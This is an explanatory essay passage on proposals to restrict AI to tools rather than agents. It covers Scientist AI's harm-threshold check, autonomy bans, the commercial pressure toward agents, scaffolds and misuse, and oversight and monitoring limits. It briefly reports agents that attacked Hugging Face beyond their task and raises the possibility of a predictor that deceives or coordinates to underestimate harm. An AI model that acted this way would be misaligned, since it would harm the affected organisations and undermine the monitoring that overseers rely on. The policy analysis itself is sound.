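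*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. Most text would enter the training data as a claim that somebody made. The system would learn from the AI Village emails, for example, that an agent wrote that Heifer had validated its tool, not that Heifer had done so. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happens after people act on it, and Karnofsky's premise about deception requires that kind of reward.

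To check an agent, the system would compare the probability of harm if an action goes ahead (*p*₁) with the probability if it does not (*p*₀). It would block the action if

ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) > *α*,

where *α* is a threshold that people choose. With *α* = 1, the check would allow an action that doubles a risk from 1% to 2%, which scores 0.70. It would block one that raises a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000, which scores 2.30, even though the first action adds more than 1,000 times as much risk. A single threshold would therefore suit some harms much better than others.

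The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper assumes that such predictors are rare to begin with and that nothing in training favours them. The proof does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Several checks by the same system could also all miss the same problem.

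The design is also incomplete, because Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe what the data-labeling step must achieve but not a finished method for doing it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expresses doubt that the approach would work in theory or in practice, and predicts that it would suffer the same alignment failures as agents.

### Where should a ban begin?

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, as they have limited other dangerous technologies, including nuclear weapons. Aguirre says that companies are racing to build such systems, that no organisation can be trusted to control what it can't predict or understand, and that powerful tools could provide much of what people want from AI. Aguirre proposes measures including hard limits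 on computing power, stronger liability and safety standards.

This ban would apply only above a high level of capability, and the agent in Operation Snowball did not need to be smarter than people to do its work. Limits on computing power would also miss small specialist models such as Antares. Aguirre accepts that tools would still carry many risks and that the limits would need international cooperation.

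Mitchell and colleagues would set the limit on autonomy much lower. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that a system free to write and run its own code beyond set limits could override its users. They think semi-autonomous systems balance risks and benefits better, and conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous ones. They reason that inaccuracy might become riskier with autonomy because a wrong answer that may otherwise only mislead a reader can cause a series of further errors in an agent that works through many steps.

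They base this on a review of products and research, and do not measure how often each kind of system causes harm. They also find that more autonomous agents can be more helpful because they need less guidance. Their distinction between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous agents is hard to apply to coding agents. They describe the most autonomous level as a model that creates and runs new code, which OpenAI's Codex routinely does inside its sandbox. Codex would be allowed only if the sandbox counts as a set limit, so the rule depends on how well the sandbox works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a sandbox and a narrow task, so they were nominally semi-autonomous.

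### Do agents always win?

A ban on AI agents would have to withstand commercial pressure, which Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* will never go away. People want results more than advice, and removing the person from a process makes it faster. Agents can also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to try. An agent can also always do a tool's job by answering and taking no other action. Gwern concludes that people who use agents will outcompete those who use only tools, so a world with only tools would be unstable.

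The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, by which even a small share of human work limits how fast the whole process can go. By 2026, much of the evidence supported Gwern's argument. Tools that change something had become the majority of downloads in Stein's study, and Claude Code had replaced most human approvals with an automated check. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build agents because their users want them, and that training AI to be more effective also makes it behave more like an agent.

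AI for science is also moving towards systems that act on their own. The "AI Scientist" is almost the opposite of Scientist AI, despite the similar name. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper by itself, and one of the system's papers passed peer review at a conference workshop. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes similar systems connected to automated laboratories, where they design experiments, run them and use the results to plan the next ones. Karnofsky, by contrast, expected such a system only to report its suggestions.

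In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, however, people still made most of the decisions about what to do, but few of those about how to do it. This fits Drexler's prediction better than Gwern's argument. Drexler expected competition to push quick, tactical choices onto AI while people kept the strategic ones, because an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, and strategic decisions can usually wait for a person. The comparison is rough because choosing what a program should do is a modest kind of strategy. The split may also change as models improve.

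The claim that an agent can always do a tool's job also depends on the agent learning when not to act, as Gwern states. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not learned this well enough. A business that cares about such failures may choose a slower system with more human control. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents, so the pressure to adopt them makes a ban harder to keep but not impossible.

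### Adding the missing loop

Even if every developer sold only tools, some buyers would turn them into agents by adding a scaffold that carries out each answer and reports the result back. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do this with their Scientist AI, on purpose or by accident. Karnofsky observes that programmers can turn an agent into a tool by replacing the step that acts with one that reports, but they can also do the reverse.

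ARTEX supplies the scaffold and leaves users to connect a model, so turning a model into an agent may require little of them. A ban on agents would therefore have to cover scaffolds, which are ordinary software that people can copy in seconds. A company that hosts a model could look for accounts that send requests in a steady loop, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a private computer this way.

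The danger depends on how general the tool is. A protein-design model run in a loop would only design more proteins, because it cannot plan a campaign or write an email. In Provos's security workflow, even a small general model could not direct the other agents. Narrow specialists are therefore much safer in this respect than a general model that developers call a tool.

Limiting AI to tools does less to prevent deliberate misuse. The fake earthquake charity used only specialist models, which a ban on agents would allow. If the ban led companies to invest in small specialist models instead and publish the weights, criminals could gain more skills, and nobody could take the models back. A fully effective ban would stop agents from turning unskilled people into capable attackers, but tools would still do this for unskilled people who can plan.

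Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose guarding against misuse with laws, treaties and another Scientist AI that screens questions and answers. To be reliable, this checker would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks and have enough context, since a single request often reveals little.

### Can attention to one danger hide the other?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that fear of runaway AI leads to poor policy. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control through familiar methods such as monitoring and limited access. They regard catastrophic misalignment as highly speculative. They want most of the protection against misuse to be outside the model. A request for a persuasive email does not show the model whether the sender is a marketer or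 a fraudster, but an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is spreading much faster than this, partly because professionals start using it before their institutions approve. It also argued that society should prepare for some dangers before there is firm evidence of them, because by the time that evidence arrives it may be too late.

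The events of 2026 partly support both sides. After the Hugging Face attack, misalignment is no longer only a theoretical problem, although the attack was far from catastrophic. Familiar methods would also have helped a great deal, since OpenAI's later monitoring system would have raised the alarm before the break-in. The critics have the better case on speed when it comes to criminals, because a criminal who downloads ARTEX does not need to wait for an institution to approve it.

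Focusing on either threat can lead people to neglect the other. OpenAI's hacking test was mostly relevant to misuse, but the attack came from the agents themselves. A government that adopted Aguirre's limits and considered the problem solved would be neglecting misuse, because the limits would not affect ARTEX or the fake veteran.

### What a ban would change

The versions of the proposal differ most in how many of today's systems they would stop.

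| What people may not build | What this would remove | What would remain | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent | Accidents by companies' own agents, and crimes delegated to commercial agents | Human-directed assembly, and agents that criminals build from open-weight models | High |
| Agents without firm limits | The agents with the most freedom | Misuse of limited agents, and accidents when the limits fail | Moderate |
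| General agents smarter than people | The most extreme forms of loss of control | Most of the kinds of attack seen in 2025 and 2026 | Low at first |

These effects depend on companies and governments everywhere complying. If only some do, the others gain an advantage, and so do criminals who ignore the ban.

How much defenders would lose if AI were built only as tools depends on the task. A person spending 30 seconds on each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded would need 147 hours to read them all, whereas AI helped the company analyse the attack in hours. A tool could do much of that work, because sorting records does not require permission to act. A tool could also do much of the work of searching software for flaws, as long as ordinary software feeds the files to the model and people review what it finds.

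The ban would hurt defenders more where they have to act quickly. A security team that must direct every step of testing and installing a fix could fall behind systems like exploit_agent. Ordinary software can take some simple precautions by itself, such as disabling a login that has leaked online. For less predictable work, the team would probably want an agent that can change only the team's own systems, which the strictest version of the ban would forbid.
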